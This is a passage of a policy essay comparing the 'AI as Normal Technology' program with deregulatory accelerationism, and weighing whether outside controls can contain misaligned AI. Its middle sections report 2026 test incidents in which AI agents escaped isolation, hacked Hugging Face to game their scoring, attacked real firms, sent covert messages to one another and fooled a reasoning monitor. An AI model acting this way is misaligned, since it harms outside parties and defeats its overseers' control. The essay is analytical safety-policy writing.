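Frontier developers and armed forces, the adopters that most worry the AI Futures Project, will use powerful AI even without training grants or open data. Governments can therefore direct such help to clinics, schools, courts and small firms, where adoption is slow and weak defenses are common. This would spread the benefits of AI more widely and add little to the danger from those developers and militaries, provided that the help does not also fund their data centers.

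## How the program differs from deregulation

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licenses for AI developers and want governments to help AI spread. Many technology investors and the officials who shaped the Trump administration's early AI policy agree on both points. But these investors and officials mostly hold a broader position, deregulatory accelerationism, the view that government should remove rules so that AI advances and spreads faster. The two groups disagree about what government should do instead of licensing.

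### The case for leaving AI alone

Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he welcomed the veto of SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, and worried about the hundreds of other AI bills in state legislatures. He accepts that existing law applies to AI but would add to it only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems", and he thought the debate about those risks still rested on hypotheticals. He had also warned a Senate forum, in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), that "AI doomerism", backed by little or no data, could lead to rules that stifle innovation.

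Like Casado, Narayanan and Kapoor ask how much marginal risk AI poses. Casado would keep existing law until the answer is known, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want new laws, such as mandatory incident reporting, to help find it.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House adopted much of the accelerationist position as official policy. It told federal agencies to find and remove rules that hold AI back and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding, and it encouraged open-weight models. But the plan also called for research on controlling AI systems, a center for sharing information about AI security threats, and a requirement that federally funded laboratories buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Narayanan and Kapoor could support all three as forms of resilience.

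### Issue by issue

Accelerationists disagree among themselves, so the right-hand column follows the Action Plan and the administration's campaign against state laws, except where it names Casado.

| Issue | Normal technology program | Deregulatory accelerationism |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Require them of large developers | No new duties until the added risk is clear (Casado) |
| State AI laws | Several regulators, ideally competing | One light national standard |
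| Open-weight models | Encourage them, but be ready to change course | Encourage them |
| Competition policy | Act against concentrated power | Help start-ups and researchers get computing power |
| Export controls | A modest measure that does little to stop AI from spreading | Enforce controls on advanced chips more strictly |
| Taxes and redistribution | Strengthen safety nets; consider taxing AI companies | Retrain workers; no new tax on AI companies |
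| Liability | Useful but limited; make the law clearer | Avoid legal theories that burden AI |
| Racing China | Spread AI through the economy | Win the race by removing rules, building data centers and exporting American AI |

The two positions are closest on open models, and both oppose licensing. They differ most on taxes and competition. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to increase inequality if governments do nothing, so they want to share the gains and limit the power of the largest companies, for instance with the market tools that Ramzanali proposes.

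The accelerationists in government want more restrictions on exports than Narayanan and Kapoor do. This makes sense if the aim is to win a race, because a country can win by speeding itself up or by slowing its rival down. The same concern for national security later led the administration to restrict American companies too. Trump officials had spent months dismissing security risks from AI, but Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a marked change after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. By the summer, the White House was deciding which companies could use the newest models, so its record since then is a poor guide to what accelerationists want.

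Ding's research on earlier industrial revolutions leads Narayanan and Kapoor to a different view of competition with China. If a country gains power mainly by using a technology widely, good technical training and reliable electricity matter more than a few months' lead in building models. The Action Plan also promotes training and a better electric grid, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. It becomes a conflict when officials argue that even a basic transparency rule would give China the lead. Trahan (2026), a Democratic member of Congress and a party to this dispute, replies in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that California's frontier AI law took effect in January and the state is still home to many of the leading companies. Eleven months under an undemanding law is a weak test, but it counts against the claim that any rule would be ruinous.

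The two sides overlap more on liability. Narayanan and Kapoor think lawsuits are better suited to AI than assessing every risk in advance, but they accept that causes are hard to prove and that fear of being sued can discourage useful products. Accelerationists also make the second point. Yet anyone who says existing law is enough has to accept cases like California's suit against OpenAI, brought under the state's general business law. According to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, the suit accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing models without the safeguards needed to protect the public.

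### Where the federal override stands

State laws are the clearest test of the difference because the administration and its allies in Congress have repeatedly tried to override them. The table draws on Trahan's account and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

| Date | Federal move | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
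| 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill | The House passed it; the Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Late 2025 | The same ban in a defense bill | Failed |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | No court ruling |
| March 20, 2026 | White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law |
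| July 1, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal stating that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill | Not passed; one of its sponsors is rewriting it |

Congress has therefore not overridden state AI laws. The campaign may still have had an effect in Colorado. In 2024, the state passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It was the only state law that the executive order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In April 2026, the federal government joined a suit against the law by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Justice Department argued that the law was unconstitutional because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races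 and sexes. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on notifying people. The state had other reasons to reconsider, so the lawsuit may not have been decisive.

Colorado's original law regulated uses of AI, which is the kind of regulation Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. They might well have wanted to change it, because it treated whole areas such as hiring as high-risk, which they consider a mistake. But they would have wanted better rules for those uses rather than a court order against the law.

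Congress has taken a different approach from the administration's. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years but let them regulate its use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock called it the best federal plan yet for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The narrower FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would keep state rules for the organizations and people who use AI.

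Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors want to spare companies a patchwork of state rules. This aim is reasonable, but the cost of a patchwork falls most heavily on small companies. A start-up that needed a separate $20,000 audit of its hiring tool in each of 50 states would pay $1 million. The bill would not reduce that start-up's audit costs, but it would simplify the rules for a few very large developers, which can most easily afford to follow several sets.

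On November 19, Trahan proposed turning the federal override of state laws into a floor, so that more protective state laws would stay in force. Illinois, for example, requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers. If a federal law required an audit only every two years, a floor would preserve the Illinois rule, which an ordinary override could cancel. The comparison would be harder if a state required developers to publish their test results and the federal law required a confidential audit, because someone would have to decide which protects people more.

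A federal floor would suit Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for many regulators. Its chances improved in November, when Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that new rules must also survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. A law that satisfies both Congress and the president will be hard to write, so states will probably keep their AI laws for some time.

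### Why rules can speed adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the tradeoff between regulation and AI adoption a false one, whereas accelerationists usually assume that removing rules speeds adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that badly designed rules slow adoption, especially rules that lock in today's business models and product categories. But they expect many obstacles to remain after a government removes rules, and some of those obstacles exist because rules are missing or unclear.

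A hypothetical employer could save $100,000 a year with a hiring tool. Nobody has settled what counts as an adequate test for bias, and the employer fears a 5% chance each year of losing a $3 million discrimination case. The expected loss is $150,000 a year, so the employer does not buy the tool. If a law defined an acceptable audit that cost $20,000 a year and lowered the chance of losing such a case to 1%, the audit and the remaining legal risk would together cost $50,000 a year, and buying the tool would make sense.

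These numbers are invented, and if the audit cost $100,000 instead, the employer would again decide against the tool. But the example does show why repealing an AI law may not help. Older civil rights laws would still apply, so the employer would face the same lawsuit and know less about how to avoid it.

Other obstacles have little to do with rules about AI. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point to American air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. Modernizing it takes money and cooperation between many organizations. An accelerationist can fairly answer that procurement rules are part of the problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who also criticize excessive procedure, would agree. But even with simpler rules, someone would still have to pay for the new system and install it while keeping the airports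 open.

### Two objections to "normal"

Audrey Watters, who writes critically about technology in education, thinks the program has more in common with the industry than Narayanan and Kapoor admit. She made this argument in a talk on November 23, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026). She agrees with them that predictions of doom give technology all the power and people none. But to her, the word "normal" similarly suggests that technology always moves in one direction, called progress, and that people can only adapt. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied industrial automation in postwar America and argued that corporate and military interests shaped it. Noble wrote that engineers presented their work as neutral, and that this protected it from political scrutiny.

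This is only partly fair as a reading of the 2025 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own path, and concentrated power is among their main concerns. Watters also asks what changed between *AI Snake Oil* and "normal", and answers that AI still does not work as advertised. That answer is too sweeping for a year in which AI found thousands of real flaws in widely used software.

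Her objection applies better to the policy of speeding adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor treat a school or court that uses little AI mainly as a case of slow diffusion, with obstacles to remove. But a school might use little AI because its board looked carefully at AI tutors and decided that children learn better without them. Narayanan and Kapoor's commitment to value pluralism should lead them to respect that decision, but they write much more about helping institutions adopt AI than about helping them refuse it.

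*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, objects from the opposite side. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about slow change in the labor market, but denies that this makes AI normal. It argues that a transformation can take decades and still differ in kind from earlier ones, and that AI can do some of the thinking that earlier technologies only helped people do. The essay compares their faith in people working with AI to Garry Kasparov's belief about chess. After losing to a computer in 1997, Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the best computer alone, but by about 2013 the human partner no longer helped.

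The essay nevertheless concludes that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be correct. It argues that if AI is exceptionally powerful, slowing down defenders while adversaries speed up would be especially dangerous, and the West has to keep control of the technology's direction. Agreement from such different premises is a good sign for the program, since Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense even if they are wrong about AI. But the agreement is only partial. Helping hospitals and software companies defend themselves fits both views, while someone who wants the West to keep control has much less reason to favor releasing open-weight models, which China can download as easily as anyone else.

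### Judging a program by who uses it

Critics of the industry may distrust the program simply because investors make similar arguments. Fortune (2024) quotes Casado, a venture capitalist, as saying of people in his position, "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation". He admitted that he had driven it in the fight over SB 1047, and hoped that academics and technologists would lead in future. If they did, researchers such as Narayanan and Kapoor would be useful to him whether or not they wanted to be.

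Accelerationists did not need the word "normal" to oppose new AI laws. Casado was using marginal risk to argue against them four months before the Knight Institute published the essay. The essay does have at least one personal link to the White House, since Narayanan and Kapoor thank Dean Ball for comments on a draft, and Ball then joined the administration and helped write the Action Plan. But they also thank Ajeya Cotra, who has long studied how AI might escape human control, so the link is evidence of wide consultation more than of influence. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the label has appealed to people in charge of AI strategy in various industries, who had always expected slow adoption but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. These people are deciding how to use AI, which does not make them opponents of regulation.

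Self-interest doesn't refute an investor's case against licensing or an AI executive's warning of catastrophe. But politicians rarely adopt a whole policy program. Rejecting a licensing bill requires no spending and pleases powerful companies, while resilience needs years of spending, and transparency rules and taxes on AI companies meet strong opposition. A government can therefore easily reject licensing without adopting the rest of the program. The US government did something like this when it rejected calls for a slowdown while cutting the staff and budget of its cybersecurity agency.

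Narayanan and Kapoor offer resilience as the alternative to restrictions, so their case against restrictions depends on the measures that a government leaves out if it only deregulates. They cannot control who quotes them, but they could make their opposition to licensing conditional, for example by opposing a particular license only if the same legislature funds the defenses meant to replace it. They came close to this in May 2026, when they warned that neglecting resilience would force governments into extraordinary measures, but they did not name a budget or a deadline. An accelerationist would have no use for such a condition, so stating it would also make their position much harder to confuse with accelerationism.

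## Whether outside controls can contain misaligned AI

Many of the defenses in Narayanan and Kapoor's program are meant to work against misaligned AI as well as human criminals. A hospital that limits what each account can access, for example, is safer whether a thief or a runaway program takes over an account. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can contain an AI system without first aligning it. This claim got its first serious trial in 2026, when AI agents attacked real people and organizations during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute.

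### Control without alignment

Most of the controls that the Knight Institute essay recommends lie between two extremes. At one extreme, operators trust the AI's alignment and leave safety decisions to it. At the other, a person approves every action. Narayanan and Kapoor expect approving every action to fail, either because the person starts approving everything without looking or because a competitor with less oversight takes the operator's customers.

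Limited access, monitoring and circuit breakers fall in between. AI researchers have added other methods, such as using a simpler, more reliable AI system to supervise a more capable one and having agents learn to consult a person when the stakes are high. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of supervising AI, much as factory workers came to monitor machines.

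"AI as Normal Technology" also relies on earned trust, since it expects customers to test a system before giving it important work. One objection is that a system might behave well only until it has enough power to stop doing so, which researchers call deceptive alignment. The essay accepts that leading models have already shown some deception, but calls it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can test for deception, use AI to help detect it and examine the inside of the model. If a deceptive model still gets through, existing safeguards such as a bank's financial controls would limit what it could do.

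The AI as Normal Technology guide treats superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, and its case for outside controls assumes that AI will not become much more capable than people who use AI.

### An adversary like an intelligence service

The AI Futures Project agrees that controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed at that level. But it expects AI to advance far beyond that, so it values control mainly as a way to gain time. In the less deadly version of its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better.

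To explain what would change, the group borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password and some care with email are enough against everyone else, and nothing is enough against the Mossad. The AI Futures Project argues that ordinary computer security relies on three assumptions:

- Defenders can be certain of some of their friends. A spam filter is not plotting against its user.
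- Attackers will not spend a government's resources on one ordinary victim.
- The legal system will survive the attack and keep protecting the victim's rights.

A hostile superintelligence could break all three. Governments face a similar threat from foreign intelligence services. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry about Russian spies on its payroll. Governments therefore also try to find out whether their own staff are loyal, and the equivalent of loyalty for AI is alignment.

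The analogy is a good argument for working on alignment but a weaker argument that control must fail. Intelligence agencies can't verify loyalty either, yet they have employed traitors for years and survived, partly because they limit what each officer can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of control. The AI Futures Project could reply that an agency can survive a traitor because one officer can do only limited damage.

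How good a control has to be depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day, agents try to get around a restriction in one task out of 10,000, and controls stop 99% of those attempts. One attempt a day still succeeds. The company can tolerate this if it only has to restore a database each time, as banks tolerate some fraud. But if a single success could be catastrophic, even controls that stop 99.99% of attempts are inadequate, because an attempt would still succeed about every 100 days.

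### What the agents did

The 2026 incidents all began with cybersecurity tests, in which agents try to break into practice targets. The testers had switched off safeguards that normally stop released models from carrying out attacks, because they wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The table draws on a technical report from OpenAI, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents, and the *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

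| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 8–13 | Four incidents, one of them in January | July 25–28 |
| Task | Exploit flaws in practice software | Retrieve hidden data in what the prompt called a simulation without internet access | Retrieve hidden data from a simulated network |
| Internet access | Blocked, but the agents got around the controls | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
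| What agents did | Broke into Hugging Face | Broke into several outside organizations | Submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, while searching old records | The institute's security team |
| Known harm | Access to some internal data and credentials | Included bulk copying of user data and deleted records | None found |

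OpenAI had earlier warnings. Its staff trace the breach to May 7, according to Fortune (2026). That month, agents began leaving notes for one another in a service meant to supply them with software. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, so it took it offline and made repairs. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had found a new way to exchange messages.

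The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly described an attack by an AI it could not identify. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets it hosts, though it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could fool the scoring program. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They recognized that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but joined in because they expected it to help the other agents cheat.

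Nobody noticed Anthropic's incidents as they happened. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three. In August it found the one from January. The clearest damage was to a company that shared its name with the fictional target of an exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then copied user data and deleted records. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after realizing the systems were real. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually kept going when researchers reran the test from earlier points.

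Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. It later decided that it had trusted Claude's stated beliefs too much. Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, said repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran the test with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

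The British institute ran its exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July came from six of its 141,006 runs. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Claude may never have reached the internet in most of Anthropic's runs, but they suggest that the rate depends heavily on the conditions of the run. In some of the institute's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also took unauthorized actions in runs with correct instructions.

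The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour. By then, a human maintainer had refused the malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

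### What each side can claim

Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that the damage was limited and many of the causes were ordinary mistakes. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also found that the safeguards on Fable 5, a model it has released, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. UK AISI also takes alignment seriously, but its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, which is the idea of control without alignment.

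Defenses outside the developers' control also worked. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses AI to sort through security alerts. It then tried to use leading commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defenders need capable models that nobody else can switch off.

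The AI Futures Project can reply that misaligned agents reached outside systems several times in one year, at a level of ability that people could still handle. OpenAI's case is the hardest to blame on a missing control, because the company had intended to isolate the agents and they got out through a previously unknown flaw. The agents were only trying to pass a test, so the limited damage is weak evidence of how well the same controls would hold against a system with larger aims. Even in the British case, the institute says that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

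The incidents cast some doubt on the first two of the group's three assumptions. Hundreds of agents targeted Hugging Face over one weekend, and together they did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even over a long run. A criminal would normally spend far less effort on one victim, but effort on this scale is likely to get cheaper.

Defenders also can't be certain that every AI system meant to help them will do so. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen did reliably catch this behavior. More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

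The third assumption held completely. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, OpenAI contained its agents once it understood what had happened, and California sued the company. The AI Futures Project's argument requires an AI that could overpower a legal system, and nothing in these incidents resembles one.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control is not particularly hard looks much weaker. Well-known methods would have prevented most of these incidents, but some of the field's most expert organizations did not apply them properly. Small companies and hospitals will not find it easier. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that agents trained to pursue a single goal over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real-world settings. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a major AI platform, were pursuing a test score, and they were effective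 enough to break in.

Treating deception as an engineering problem has had some success. In a recreated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. Anthropic cautions that simulation results may not carry over to the real world. It did not find a definite cause for Mythos 5's self-serving reasoning, but it found that additional alignment training reduced such reasoning. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from alignment, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a secondary defense.

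### Do people test agents before trusting them?

Narayanan and Kapoor expected that if a robot stole paperclips, its owner would shut it down at once, and the British institute responded in much the same way. OpenAI, however, let a test continue after the June alert, and it restarted testing two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its services. Anthropic runs these evaluations before it releases a model, but it didn't discover until August what had happened in January. Testing can't keep an unreliable system out of important work if nobody examines the results.

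Passing the tests may not show much either. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. After an agent has written good code for months, its owner knows that it can do so under normal conditions but has learned little about what it will do when a task turns out to be impossible.

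The earned-trust argument also assumes that people keep using the same system they tested. A developer can change a chatbot for millions of users overnight. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, which in 2025 began calling itself "MechaHitler" after what the group describes as an untested update. Its developer took it down briefly, and people then went back to asking it for facts. Answering questions on a social network is not very consequential, but that summer the Defense Department also signed contracts worth a total of $800 million with Grok's developer and three other AI companies.

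Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, which leaves military buyers as a large gap in the argument. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the supplier gave a warning about reliability that a cautious customer would have raised itself. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says agents may also work on critical infrastructure, financial services and AI safety research.

The idea of earned trust fits some industries well. Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded carefully and became the leader, while Uber neglected safety and had to sell its self-driving unit. But regulators could take away a self-driving company's license, and a crash damaged its reputation at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks of AI to act as a "natural check" on how much control people give up. That check is weaker when the harm falls on someone else, as it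 did on Hugging Face, which had to rebuild its compromised systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this problem in other industries, where companies neglected safety until regulation made them pay for the harm. They could apply the same reasoning here and argue that earned trust requires rules. An agent might start with permission only to read files, gain permission to change them after an independent review of its record, and lose it after a serious violation. The British institute has taken a small step in this direction by requiring its staff to justify giving an agent internet access during a test. Such access used to be the default in its cybersecurity exercises.

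## Whether frontier development is left ungoverned

The British institute's rule about internet access covers only its own staff. No regulator sets a similar rule for companies that test or use their newest models in-house. Narayanan and Kapoor want most rules to apply where people use AI, but a developer could build a dangerous system and lose control of it before selling it.

### The objection, step by step

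Critics of the program can argue as follows:

1. Use-based rules start to apply when AI enters a regulated activity, such as medicine or driving.
2. A developer that uses its newest model to write code and run experiments is not doing any of these things.
3. Developers want to automate AI research in this way.
4. If they succeed, their models could improve very quickly before anyone outside sees them.
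5. The most dangerous loss of control could therefore happen before any sector's rules applied.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined this danger in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Its researchers feared that a misaligned model doing AI research could gain hidden influence over later models, and that a company with far better AI than anyone else could become extremely powerful without the public knowing. They wanted developers to decide in advance who may use a new model and for what, to monitor it for deception, and to tell governments about its abilities. American law already regulates what some laboratories do internally. For example, a laboratory must register with the government before keeping certain dangerous pathogens, even if it never sells anything.

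The first three steps are mostly right. "Ungoverned" is a little too strong, because general law still applies and California's SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. But neither gives officials a say before a developer starts using a new model.

OpenAI had to make such a decision in 2026, after its agents broke into one of its own software services. In *Import AI 468*, Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, repeats Zvi Mowshowitz's conclusion that OpenAI went on training the same model, which may have learned that breaking in was a good way to complete tasks. Clark warns that outsiders don't know the full facts and urges OpenAI to explain what it did. No law required OpenAI to get anyone's approval.

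### Rules for companies

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed a way to fill the gap in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Under entity-based regulation, rules apply to a company because of the kind of company it is, regardless of which model it builds or sells. Governments supervise banks in a similar way, looking at how the whole bank handles risk as well as at particular loans. For AI, the rules might apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. A regulator could then ask how such a company protects its models from theft, what work it gives them internally, and who checks the results.

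Rules triggered by a model's training can miss important changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of overall capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. A rule based only on pretraining would have treated the two models alike, while a rule for companies would have covered both.

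Entity-based rules would also spare most start-ups and university laboratories. But a spending threshold would miss a small company that found a cheap method or stole a leading model. A large company might try to divide its research among subsidiaries, so the law would have to count their spending together.

Such a law would be precautionary, so it could meet only one of Kapoor and Narayanan's three criteria for an extraordinary intervention, as with a licensing law aimed only at loss of control. They could probably accept a version that required inspections and disclosure, but one that required a company to get permission before using a new model internally would be much closer to the licensing they oppose.

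### Why limits outside the laboratory might still bind

Narayanan and Kapoor reply mainly to the fourth step. They doubt that automating some of a laboratory's work would lead to explosive progress. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggests that researchers would still have to wait for computing power and for data from real-world experiments. There may also be obstacles that nobody has noticed because something else is holding up progress. For example, few people realized how much AI would depend on new energy infrastructure until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers.

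The argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times faster. The table shows the result for *k* = 100.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as fast |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |

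Narayanan and Kapoor write that even a hundredfold speedup would do little to accelerate progress if many bottlenecks remained. That is right if AI can speed up only half of the work in AI research, but not if it can speed up nearly all of it. The dispute is therefore about how large that share is.

The AI Futures Project doubts that real-world data will be a lasting bottleneck. Human teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a system that learned as efficiently would not need decades of practice. People also have hundreds of millions of conversations with ChatGPT every day, and a more efficient system could learn a great deal about society from them. Faster learning is therefore possible, but this argument does not establish how soon developers will achieve it.

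Both sides expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, though the AI Futures Project adds that a gradual increase can still be very fast. If the increase is gradual, there may be no single event that marks when governments should act.

### Two rejected papers

Narayanan and Kapoor helped run an experiment that is the most direct evidence for their reply. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublicized papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers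 as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers rejected both, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had started with sensible ideas, much like those the human researchers had first tried. But they gave up on these ideas after small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

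The agents did the engineering much better. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing servers without help, although the researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The collaborators' predictions about the papers were more accurate. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that reviewers would lean toward accepting one.

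Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they themselves had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is near. They published the reviews and reran one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in a similar way.

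A bigger problem for this debate is that the study could not test the models that developers use internally. Even Anthropic's public Fable 5 was unsuitable, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The experiment therefore shows what outsiders could get from agents in mid-2026, while the objection is about what developers can do with models that outsiders can't use.

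It is also unclear how much of AI research has to be open-ended. Agents have improved quickly at tasks with a measurable score. Clark describes a benchmark called PostTrainBench, in which an AI system tries to improve a small language model. The top score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026, and a system built by the start-up Intology later reached 44.7%, compared with a human baseline of 51.1%. If steady gains on such tasks are enough to build much better models, agents may be able to build them without being able to write a good conference paper.

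The AI reviewers' harsh verdicts could also matter, because if AI can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its judgments to train better AI researchers. Open-ended research would then become more like tasks that a computer can check. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers had good judgment or just rejected everything.

### What OpenAI counted

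OpenAI can study its agents doing real work, including on systems that outsiders never see. Its report on this, *Research acceleration* (2026), came out on November 18. The figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need, by estimate | Tasks that agents finished unaided, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
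| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid progress in seven months, and it was fastest on the longer tasks. Agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time, but they succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

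The percentages describe tasks people chose to give agents, so they may not represent AI research as a whole. They may also understate progress if researchers gave agents harder work as the agents improved. Both the success rates and the hours of human effort are estimates.

OpenAI's figures are compatible with the rejected papers. If an agent has a 46% chance of completing each task and nobody corrects its mistakes, it would finish a project of ten consecutive tasks about once in 2,400 attempts. If a person took over whenever it failed, the same agent could save that person nearly half of the tasks. Agents can therefore speed up research considerably before they can do it alone. At a success rate of 95% per task, the agent would finish about 60% of the projects by itself, so moderate improvements in reliability could soon make a large difference.

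### What METR measured

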